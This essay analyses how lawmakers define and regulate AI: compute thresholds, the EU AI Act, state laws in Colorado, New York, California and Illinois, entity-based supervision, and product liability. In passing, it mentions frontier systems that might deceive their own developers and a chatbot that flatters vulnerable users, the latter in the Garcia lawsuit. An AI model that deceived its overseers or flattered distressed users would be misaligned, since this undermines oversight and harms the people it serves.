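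A moving threshold would keep the number of regulated models steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer planning a run could not be sure where the threshold would be when the run finished, and might not know where it was at the start if a rival had kept the size of the largest run secret.

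### What the count leaves out

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount needed fell to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2026 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2029. It would then be well below the EU's higher threshold, even if its developer had not tried to avoid it.

Erben and colleagues observe that developers have generally used such savings to train larger models, so the most advanced models still use the most compute. A compute threshold therefore works for monitoring those models, but not for catching every model that can, for example, help someone break into a power company's network, because a model trained with less compute can do that too.

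The choice of purpose also determines which way the threshold should move. Officials who want to catch a fixed level of capability should lower it as training becomes more efficient, while those who have few staff and care most about the frontier should raise it. The wording of the AI Act fits a focus on the frontier, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission does not read this as a fixed level. A model could therefore qualify one year while an equally capable model released two years later did not. This is odd for a safety rule, though less so if people have meanwhile learned to defend against what such models can do.

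Another objection is that a model's capability also depends on how much computation it uses to answer. Suppose a model solves one kind of programming problem 10% of the time, and a program can check whether an answer is right. With 30 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. This makes the model much more useful, though its weights and training compute haven't changed. Ansari gives an illustration in which a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model can reason for longer or try repeatedly. None of the legal thresholds Ansari surveyed takes the computation used to answer into account.

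Training still limits what repetition can achieve. If the model solved the problem only 0.1% of the time, 30 attempts would raise its chances to about 3%. The user must also pay for the extra computation on every question. Training compute therefore remains informative, but a regulator who knows only that figure can no longer tell what the model will do for a user willing to spend more on answers.

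The link between compute and particular harms is weaker still. According to Erben and colleagues, compute helps predict a model's average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. A small amount of further training can greatly improve one skill. The compute figure is therefore of little use in judging whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, which is presumably why the American order had a lower threshold for biological models. It is almost useless for judging whether the hiring tool rejects women who took time off to raise children, since a tiny model could learn that from old hiring decisions. Ansari also cites Hooker's stronger criticism that more compute does not consistently mean more risk.

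### Whether the laws use the number as a filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use a threshold only as an initial filter to select models for notification, testing and risk assessment, and let the results determine which safeguards a developer needs. This answers much of the criticism, because a developer whose model is wrongly flagged only has to do some tests and paperwork, and a regulator can tolerate some misses if it has another way to find dangerous models. In 2024, they thought governments were already using thresholds largely this way.

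The revoked American order fits that description well, because crossing the threshold mainly meant filing reports. The EU's lower threshold also works as a filter, since a developer can point to what its model actually does. The export rule is a poor fit, because the number itself helped determine whether a company needed a licence, without any test of what the model could do.

The EU's higher threshold is harder to classify. Much of what it triggers is scrutiny, and how much a developer must do to reduce risks depends on what the developer's assessment finds, as Heim and Koessler would want. But the duties on incidents and cybersecurity begin immediately, before any official has looked at the model. A developer that disputes the presumption must supply evidence that manifestly calls it into question, and must comply in the meantime. The Commission will not accept the argument that the developer's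 safeguards have made the model safe, because it believes the risks still need continuous management.

These rules are defensible for models above the threshold, but the scheme is weaker for models below it. The Act covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, and lets the Commission designate others with an equivalent impact. When the Commission issued its guidelines in 2025, it had not yet specified the tests for high-impact capabilities. The internal note of February 2026 then gave low priority to the criteria for designating models. In practice, therefore, a model's classification depends mostly on the compute threshold. A developer whose efficiently trained model stays below 10²⁵ may never hear from the Commission unless officials investigate on their own or the Act's scientific panel alerts them.

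## The case for regulating the system in its use

An AI model can harm job applicants when an employer uses a tool built on it and denies them interviews they deserved, but not while its weights sit on a server. Supporters of use-based rules therefore think that legal duties should depend on how a model is used, and that the amount of computation behind it is mostly irrelevant.

The same language model can write up a tennis club's minutes and help a city decide whose benefits to stop. A mistake in the minutes is a nuisance that a member can correct, while a mistake about benefits can leave a family without money for months. A rule on the model has to treat both uses alike. Lawmakers who regulate its use instead can exempt the club and put duties on the city and the firm that sold it the tool, because both know more than the model's developer about the people the tool will be used to assess.

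A list of uses may also stay relevant longer than a description of technology, since employers will still be choosing between applicants long after today's training methods are replaced. It exempts most software, too. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the AI Act.

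### What counts as an AI system

The Act's rules on uses apply only if the product is an AI system. The definition, adapted from one by the OECD, has seven elements. The European Commission's guidelines on these elements, approved in February 2025 and formally adopted in July, do not bind the courts.

| Element | How the Commission reads it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| machine-based | runs on hardware and software, including quantum computers | no software |
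| autonomy | produces an output that no person controlled or exactly specified | tools that people work entirely by hand |
| adaptiveness | *may* go on learning after deployment | nothing, because it is optional |
| objectives | has goals, whether stated or implicit | very little |
| inference | works out how to produce its outputs, using AI techniques | programs that only carry out rules people wrote |
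| outputs | produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | very little |
| influence | affects physical objects or digital surroundings | passive systems |

The autonomy element excludes less than its name suggests. A system has some autonomy if it produces the output by itself, even when a person types in every input, as with a pocket calculator. The adaptiveness element excludes nothing, so a hiring tool whose weights never change after its sale can still qualify.

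Inference is therefore the criterion that has to separate AI from ordinary software, and the Commission calls it indispensable. Inference that happens while developers build the system also counts. The hiring tool, for example, inferred how to score people when the vendor trained it on old decisions. The Commission accepts two families of technique: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based" methods, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded.

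Other legislatures have had at least as much trouble. Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compared 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used a definition that would count a sundial or a cheap calculator as AI, and a third had none.

### Regression, chess and expert systems

Most of the software the Commission excludes is easy to classify. A database that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month only follows instructions. A program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average technically learns from data, but the Commission excludes it because a basic statistical rule can perform as well.

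Linear and logistic regression are harder. Both fit a formula to past data, and logistic regression turns the result into a probability:

*z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂*

*p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

Suppose *x₁* is an applicant's years of experience, *x₂* is their years out of work, and *p* is the estimated chance that the employer would have hired them in the past. Fitting the formula to old decisions might give *b₀* = −1, *b₁* = 0.4 and *b₂* = −0.5. An applicant with five years' experience and no gap then has *z* = 1 and a probability of 73%. With a two-year gap, the same applicant would have *z* = 0 and a probability of 50%. Even a formula with only three fitted numbers can therefore give lower scores to women who took time off to raise children.

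The Commission's guidelines class regression as a method for improving mathematical optimisation, and they exclude such methods from the definition of an AI system. The Commission reasons that these methods can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calls that reasoning bizarre because a technique's age has no bearing on whether it learns. It also points out that under the Act's recitals, learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing.

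The council thinks the exclusion covers regression only when engineers use it to make a calculation run better, not when a system uses it to judge people. This is probably the better reading, because the Commission's examples are weather simulations and satellite bandwidth. But *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, reads the passage as suggesting that regression methods in general could be out of scope. The post also finds no obvious logic behind the examples as a whole.

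The definition is hard to apply to programs built on human rules. The Commission excludes a chess program that searches possible moves and rates positions by a formula its programmers wrote, but includes early medical expert systems, which apply rules that doctors supplied. Yet it lists searching among the techniques that make something AI, and elsewhere it mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems". A program that gives applicants ten points for a degree and two for each year of experience is probably outside the definition, because a recruiter wrote all the rules, but an expert system built on the same recruiter's knowledge might be inside it.

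### How a use becomes high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to check, such as a lift, or is such a product itself. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, unless the provider decides that an exemption applies. The Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation.

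General-purpose tools fit this scheme badly because a chatbot's maker may have no particular use in mind. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, would classify such a tool by how its provider presents it. The tool would count as high-risk if its sales materials and terms of service present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses. A provider whose advertisements show a recruiter sorting CVs could not avoid this classification just by forbidding use in hiring in its terms.

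None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, moved the starting dates:

| Route to high-risk status | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers' reasons were that technical standards were late and many national authorities were not in place. The European Parliament records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first standard came out only in October 2026. The standards matter to companies because a system built to them is legally presumed to comply.

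A vendor that lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before a cut-off date can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk duties until it changes the design significantly. The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". Software that only makes a lift more efficient no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people.

The same amendment banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Users break them only by using a system to produce such material, while providers break them by selling a system meant to produce it, or one that foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. The second rule for providers goes beyond regulating use, since a company can break it before anyone has misused its product. That seems sensible when the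 misusers are numerous and hard to find.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that also regulated high-risk systems. It defined these as systems that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it materially affected whether somebody could get something like a job, a loan, housing or health care, or on what terms.

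The law never took effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation with businesses that feared its costs, while some in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid the state. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. It applies from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted at the time that xAI's lawsuit might delay it.

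The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not depend on a definition of AI. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. Its duties apply when the output materially influences a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. Consequential decisions are those about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

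The two approaches treat simple hiring software differently, assuming that its scores affect who gets an interview.

| Software | An AI system in the EU? | Covered in Colorado? |
|---|---|---|
| a neural network trained on old hiring decisions | yes | yes |
| logistic regression fitted to the same decisions | disputed | yes |
| a program that adds up points by a recruiter's formula | probably not | yes |
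| the same formula in a spreadsheet that a recruiter studies by hand | no | probably not |

The last two rows contain the same arithmetic. Colorado exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, so its lawmakers still had to decide which ordinary software to cover. But their test depends on how much of the work a person does, which matters more to an applicant than how old the statistical method is.

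Colorado's legislature kept this wide coverage by reducing the law's requirements. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool and, within 30 days of rejecting one, explain what part the tool played. A rejected applicant can correct false personal data and ask for a trained person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable", but cannot demand a correction of the score itself. An applicant marked down for a career gap would learn that software had scored her, and a person might reconsider the decision. These duties would not require the employer to check whether the tool also marks down other women for career gaps.

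### Where use-based rules strain

Some critics say the EU definition covers nearly all software, and others say the Commission's exceptions leave out dangerous tools. Both complaints have some merit, but the second matters more. Wrongly including a chess program has little effect, because chess is not a listed use, whereas wrongly excluding a regression model that rejects job applicants frees its vendor from the high-risk duties altogether. A law that already filters by use can therefore define AI broadly, as Colorado's does.

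General-purpose tools are a more serious difficulty. Under the draft guidelines, a careful chatbot company would rule out use in hiring in all its materials. An employer that used the chatbot to screen applicants anyway would become the provider of a high-risk system. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give such an employer documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer could therefore have to meet a provider's duties with almost none of the knowledge a provider would have about the system.

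Rules on use also depend on users obeying them. Someone who wants a chatbot's help to break into a power company will ignore a requirement to assess risks. For such dangers, the developer may be the only party a regulator can usefully reach, which is a good reason for the AI Act to have separate rules for models.

Another objection to regulating use is that far more businesses have to comply. A few dozen companies train the largest models, while any shop with a vacancy might use a hiring tool. EU lawmakers accepted part of this objection in 2026. They extended the option of a simplified quality management system from the very smallest providers to all small and medium-sized ones. They also softened a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, partly because it weighed most on smaller businesses. In Colorado, a small employer may be able to argue that a human review of every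 rejection is not commercially reasonable. These concessions reduce the burden, but they also leave some applicants with less protection because they applied to a small firm.

### Defining systems by their fixed parts

Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, blame much of the trouble on a definition that describes what AI systems appear to do. An octopus changes colour and shape, so a definition based on those features would soon fail, while one based on its eight limbs and three hearts would last. They propose describing every AI system by three components they consider permanent, with three issues for regulators under each.

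| Component | In the hiring tool | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| decision model | the trained network and the rule for acting on its scores | whether the model suits the task; decision rules and human oversight; quality of training data |
| data | old and new applications | privacy in training; privacy and security in use; transfer and sharing |
| interface | the screen the recruiter sees | honest design; accessibility; protection of vulnerable people |

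Tomić and Štimac's most useful idea is to count the decision rule as part of the decision model. In the regression example, one applicant had a probability of 73% and the other, who had a career gap, had 50%. If the employer interviews everyone above 60%, the applicant with the career gap is out, but if it lowers the cut-off to 45%, both are in. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so an inspector who looked only at the trained model would miss the difference. They find that the Act makes providers examine training data for bias but does not explicitly require a check for bias after training.

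The framework does little to settle what counts as AI. Its components can be found even in a thermostat, which has a rule for when to heat, temperature data and a dial. The researchers name logistic regression as one possible forecasting model, which would settle the Commission's hardest case, but the components do not separate AI from other software. The framework does not have to make that distinction, because it would work alongside the Act's definition, which would still determine what regulators have authority over.

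Rules that apply regardless of use help more with general-purpose tools. A regulator could ask a chatbot's developer about training data, privacy and honest design without first listing everything people might do with the chatbot. But nobody can judge whether a 60% cut-off is fair without knowing whether it selects job applicants or songs, so the researchers keep the Act's risk categories.

They also expect a clearer list of issues to make compliance cheaper, because companies would know what a regulator would examine. That is plausible for vendors that already have duties, though they offer no cost figures. But they want regulators to be able to act on problems such as biased data in low-risk consumer products too, and the makers of those products now have few duties or none. The framework could well mean more work for those firms, however clearly a regulator explained it. They chose the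 nine issues from their own experience, five interviews and more than twenty policy documents, and accept that others might add to the list.

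## The case for regulating companies or harms instead of the technology

Rules on AI models or AI systems require a definition of the technology. Some lawyers would avoid this by putting duties on the companies that develop the most advanced AI, whatever those companies build. Others would rely on laws about injuries and unfair treatment, which can apply the same way whether a person or a machine was responsible.

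### Supervising the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that American law on the most advanced AI should mainly cover large developers. They are concerned with dangers such as systems that help with biological weapons or deceive their own developers. They leave narrow tools, such as software that processes insurance claims, to other laws.

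Critics of rules on models object mainly that companies now combine several models with other software. A developer might divide a task among hundreds of small models that are each well below a compute threshold but together are as dangerous as one large model. Or it might combine a model that can carry out long projects by itself but lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has that knowledge. Someone who tested each model separately could miss what the two can do together.

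Other risks come from how a company works. A developer might hire a saboteur, let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to catch such mistakes. An inspector could examine every model the company owns without discovering any of this.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. Once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer's later actions seldom make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Bank-style supervision suits a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers and changes every few weeks, but it suits downloadable weights less well because a developer can't monitor or correct other people's copies of a file it has published.

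Regulating companies also makes it less important to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. The law could require a developer to report regularly on dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or using, however it divides its work into models.

Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is an illustration, and they would also consider a test based on compute spending. They expect lawmakers to revise a spending test less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do.

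Regulating companies still requires a definition of the technology. The sample text defines the covered research partly by its use of "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" and partly by its aim of matching or exceeding typical human reasoning. Suppose a retailer spends $700 million on a general-purpose chatbot and $500 million on software that recommends shoes. It exceeds the spending limit only if the shoe software counts. Its accountants would also have to divide the cost of chips that train models at night and serve customers during the day. These questions resemble those Ball and Ramakrishnan raise against counting compute, such as whether to include failed training runs. But they would come up only once a year for each company, and the answer would be obvious for most of the five to ten American firms that the proposal is meant to cover.

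### The laws in California and New York

California and New York have combined the two approaches. Governor Newsom approved California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the Act with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law is not yet in force, but EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers can already register and that the attorney general has set up a team to enforce it.

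The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with "greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train such a model and has used or intends to use that much compute. The hiring vendor would therefore not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model.

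A *large* frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California uses the same two amounts, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). In New York, most of the duties depend on the revenue test.

| Under the amended RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
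|---|---|---|
| publishes basic facts about each new frontier model | yes | yes |
| reports a critical safety incident within 72 hours | yes | yes |
| publishes and follows a plan for managing catastrophic risk | no | yes |
| sends the state regular summaries of risks from its internal use of models | no | yes |
| registers and pays a share of the cost of supervision | no | yes |
| faces penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking these rules | no | yes |

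Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents (last row of the table), but the Act's general penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

New York's RAISE Act originally had no revenue test. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Both criteria describe the model, so adding a revenue test moved the law towards regulating companies. In California, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy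 and Consumer Protection Committee.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of mixture, a law that applies to a company because of its model but also covers the company's wider conduct. They thought such a law could be a sensible intermediate step. In New York, a large developer must explain how it protects unreleased model weights, governs itself and manages the risks of using its own models.

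It doesn't deliver everything they wanted. The required plan covers only the company's frontier models, so hundreds of smaller models working together could fall outside it, even at a large developer. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, so the rules still depend on where one model ends and another begins. New York largely leaves that decision to the company, which must state in its plan how it decides that a change is substantial.

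### Whether Congress will override the states

Illinois has adopted the same amounts in a law that also starts on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three state laws could lose much of their effect if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the figure of 10²⁶ operations but adds a spending test. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the revenue figure is $5 billion and the spending figure is $10 billion. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess how they handle catastrophic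 risk.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the bill it summarizes would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI.

No federal statute had overridden these laws by the end of November. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law can displace laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group disputes that either the president or the agency has this power. On 19 November,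 Trahan proposed a version of the FRONTIER Act that would leave more protective state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast also asks how the bill's exceptions would work if judges read the word "developer" broadly. A firm that fine-tunes a model and then uses it might count as a developer, which states could not regulate in these areas, or as a user, which they could.

### Divided companies and small ones

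Regulating companies gives them a reason to reorganise. A developer could split its research among several subsidiaries so that each spends less than the rule's limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Judges can disregard the legal separation between companies when the owners abuse it, and banking regulators count businesses under common control together. They also expect a bad-faith reorganisation to be conspicuous because there are so few companies at the frontier.

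The state laws already cover the simplest version, because they add affiliates' revenue to the developer's. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the New York law both define an affiliate as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or indirectly. If a developer earns $350 million and its sister company earns $250 million from renting out servers, the total is $600 million and the developer counts as large. New York's definition of a person also includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which might cover two firms that divide one training run between them.

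Looser relationships are harder to classify. A cloud company might own 30% of a developer, supply all its chips and sell its models, and the New York definitions leave unclear whether that amounts to control. The federal bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is connected to it in a similar indirect way. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a developer directly. A judge would probably resist that reading, and Congress could correct the wording with two words, but the gap shows that a law about companies needs careful definitions too.

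The more serious objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing yet has almost no revenue, so it would not count as a large developer in California or New York, however powerful its models. The federal bill's lower revenue threshold reduces this problem but does not remove it. A test based on spending would cover that laboratory, but not a firm that builds an equally capable model cheaply a few years later, after methods have improved.

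Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. They think that if dangerous abilities spread to many firms, society would still need to supervise the leading firms, which would meet new risks first. They admit to having no "very good answer" for everybody else, but they suggest large investments in protecting infrastructure and warn that strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. Their proposal is therefore best understood as a way to watch a few companies closely. It could not replace every rule on models or uses, and they do not say it should.

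### Law about harms

Liability and discrimination law apply to small companies as well as large ones, because they depend on what happened to the victim. In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses gives a general reason for starting with the harm. She argues that "technology" is a poor target for regulation, since the usual reasons for regulating, such as danger to health or a failing market, apply to old and new technologies alike. She thinks lawmakers should focus on change, because a new practice can leave a gap in the law, make it unclear how an old rule applies, or make the rule cover too much or too little. A legislator who follows this advice asks which existing rules no longer work, and may find that a general "AI law" is the wrong remedy.

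An old rule in American discrimination law can cover AI hiring tools without defining AI. An employer may be liable for a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally, unless it can justify the practice. If a hiring tool selects 300 of 1,000 men for interview and 200 of 1,000 women, the women's selection rate is two-thirds of the men's. That is below the four-fifths that federal guidelines of 1978 used as a rough warning sign. The calculation is the same for a neural network, a logistic regression or a recruiter with a checklist.

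In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California had to decide whether this law also applies to the firm that supplies the software. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system and that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a task to software from delegating it to a person. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools had discriminated.

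Lin reasoned in part that the software, as Mobley described it, did more than apply employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. A vendor whose program only adds up points by a recruiter's formula could therefore argue that it is not the employer's agent. The European Commission's definition of AI relies on a similar distinction, but Lin needed it only to decide whether the vendor was responsible along with the employer, who could be liable in either case.

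The EU's 2024 directive on product liability does not define AI, but it expressly includes software as a product. It covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. A claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that one is likely. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

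The directive would not help a woman whom the hiring tool rejected because of a career gap. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. A law about harms defines the harm instead of the technology, so a victim whose loss falls outside that definition needs another law.

### Acting after the damage

These laws mostly take effect after someone has been hurt, though a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. But Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns.

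Suppose a developer worth $50 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the developer can lose at most the $50 million it has, so its own expected loss is no more than $500,000 a year. It would have no financial reason to pay $2 million a year for a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $50 million a year in expected damage. Small firms with dangerous models are therefore a problem for liability law too, even though it formally applies to them. Compulsory insurance might help if insurers could price a kind of accident that has never happened.

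Individual victims face a different obstacle, which is a lack of information. A rejected applicant sees only her own result and can't calculate selection rates without the employer's records. She may not even know that software was involved. Harm-based law therefore works better alongside duties to keep records and notify people, such as Colorado's, but the law still has to define when those duties apply.

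### Whether software is a product

American product liability law developed around physical goods, and judges have disagreed about whether it covers software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation that developed a risk score New Jersey courts used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A man released under that system had been charged with killing her son. The Third Circuit held that the score was not a product under the state's law because it was neither tangible nor commercially distributed.

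A federal judge in Florida took a different approach in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the company's chatbots. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review that distinction in this case. The distinction may be difficult to apply to other chatbots because a tendency to flatter unhappy users, for example, comes from how engineers trained the model but appears only in what the chatbot writes.

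The European directive treats software as a product but leaves open whether a chatbot's answer counts as part of the software or as information. Its recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, including the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software". The directive also exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for that product. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the patient's lawyers will call the answer a malfunction of defective software, and the company's lawyers may compare it to a mistake in a book.

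## Where a model ends and a system begins

The EU's AI Act gives some duties to companies that develop general-purpose AI models and others to companies that build systems from those models. A firm that adapts a downloaded model therefore has to work out whether it has changed the model, built a system around it, or both. The Act does not settle this because, as Sun and colleagues point out, it never defines an AI model.

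Clear definitions are scarce elsewhere too. Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" came within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They kept only 37 of the 896 papers they screened. They also read more than 80 regulations, standards and policy documents, including key ones from the EU, the United States and China. Altogether they counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model, with some definitions counted twice. Because they relied mostly on English-language material, they may have missed other ways of dividing AI into parts.

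### How the OECD changed the word "model"

Most official definitions go back to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD based its first description of AI on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a model is a program's knowledge of how the world works. A household robot with such a model can predict that food in a closed fridge will go bad, even though it can't see inside. A different part of the program decides what to do about it.

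Sun and colleagues compare three OECD texts and find that the word changed its meaning between them.

| OECD text | What "model" means | In the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | a representation of the system's surroundings, separate from the "operational logic" that turns inputs into outputs | what the tool has learned about applicants, but not the step that ranks them |
| 2022 | still a representation in the text, but the diagram puts the model where the operational logic had been | what the tool has learned (following the text), or nearly the whole tool (following the diagram) |
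| 2024 | a core component that makes inferences, which can be any function that turns inputs into outputs | the trained network that produces the scores |

The OECD merged several parts of its framework in 2022 to simplify it. In 2024, it widened its definition of "model" because some programs had no model under the 2019 definition. These programs learn by trial and error which action to take, without predicting how the world will respond. The new definition includes them, but the OECD kept the older meaning in the same document.

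Sun and colleagues think each revision made the confusion worse. But the newest meaning does match how engineers now talk, since they call a large language model a "model" even after fine-tuning has made it a less faithful picture of its training text. The OECD also wrote for general guidance and said in 2024 that its definition of an AI system deliberately left liability aside. Its concepts caused trouble when the EU borrowed them for a law that has to assign specific duties to specific companies.

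SB 1047, a California safety bill for very large models that the governor vetoed in September 2024, defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs. Howard (2024), in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, traced this wording to American and foreign definitions, all of which described systems. Howard concluded that the bill covered no large model, because a model on its own is not yet a system.

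A judge would probably have resisted a reading that left the bill with nothing to regulate. Howard's stronger argument is that a developer could not meet a duty to guarantee that a model is safe, because nobody can do so before knowing what system it will become part of. But Howard accepts that moving the duty to systems would prevent accidents by well-meaning users without stopping someone who wanted to cause harm.

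### Sorting the parts of the hiring tool

Sun and colleagues reached their own definition of a model, as trained parameters plus their architecture, by taking three criteria from the OECD's 2024 text. A part belongs to the model if:

1. it is a core component that the system needs to make inferences;
2. its parameters change during training;
3. those parameters usually stay fixed once the system is in use.

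Applied to the hiring tool, the criteria give these results.

| Part | Core component? | Trained? | Fixed in use? | In the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| add-on file from fine-tuning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| written instructions (the system prompt) | no, an input | no | no parameters | no |
| database of job descriptions | possibly | no | no parameters | no |
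| filter with a list of forbidden words | unclear | no | no parameters | no |
| filter that is a small neural network | unclear | yes | yes | perhaps |

They then simplify the criteria to one question: whether a component consists of trained parameters. The answer is clear for the weights and the database, and fairly clear for the add-on file.

The architecture contains no trained numbers, so it fails the test, but Sun and colleagues include it in the model because weights cannot calculate anything without it. This is sensible, though it means the test alone does not define the model.

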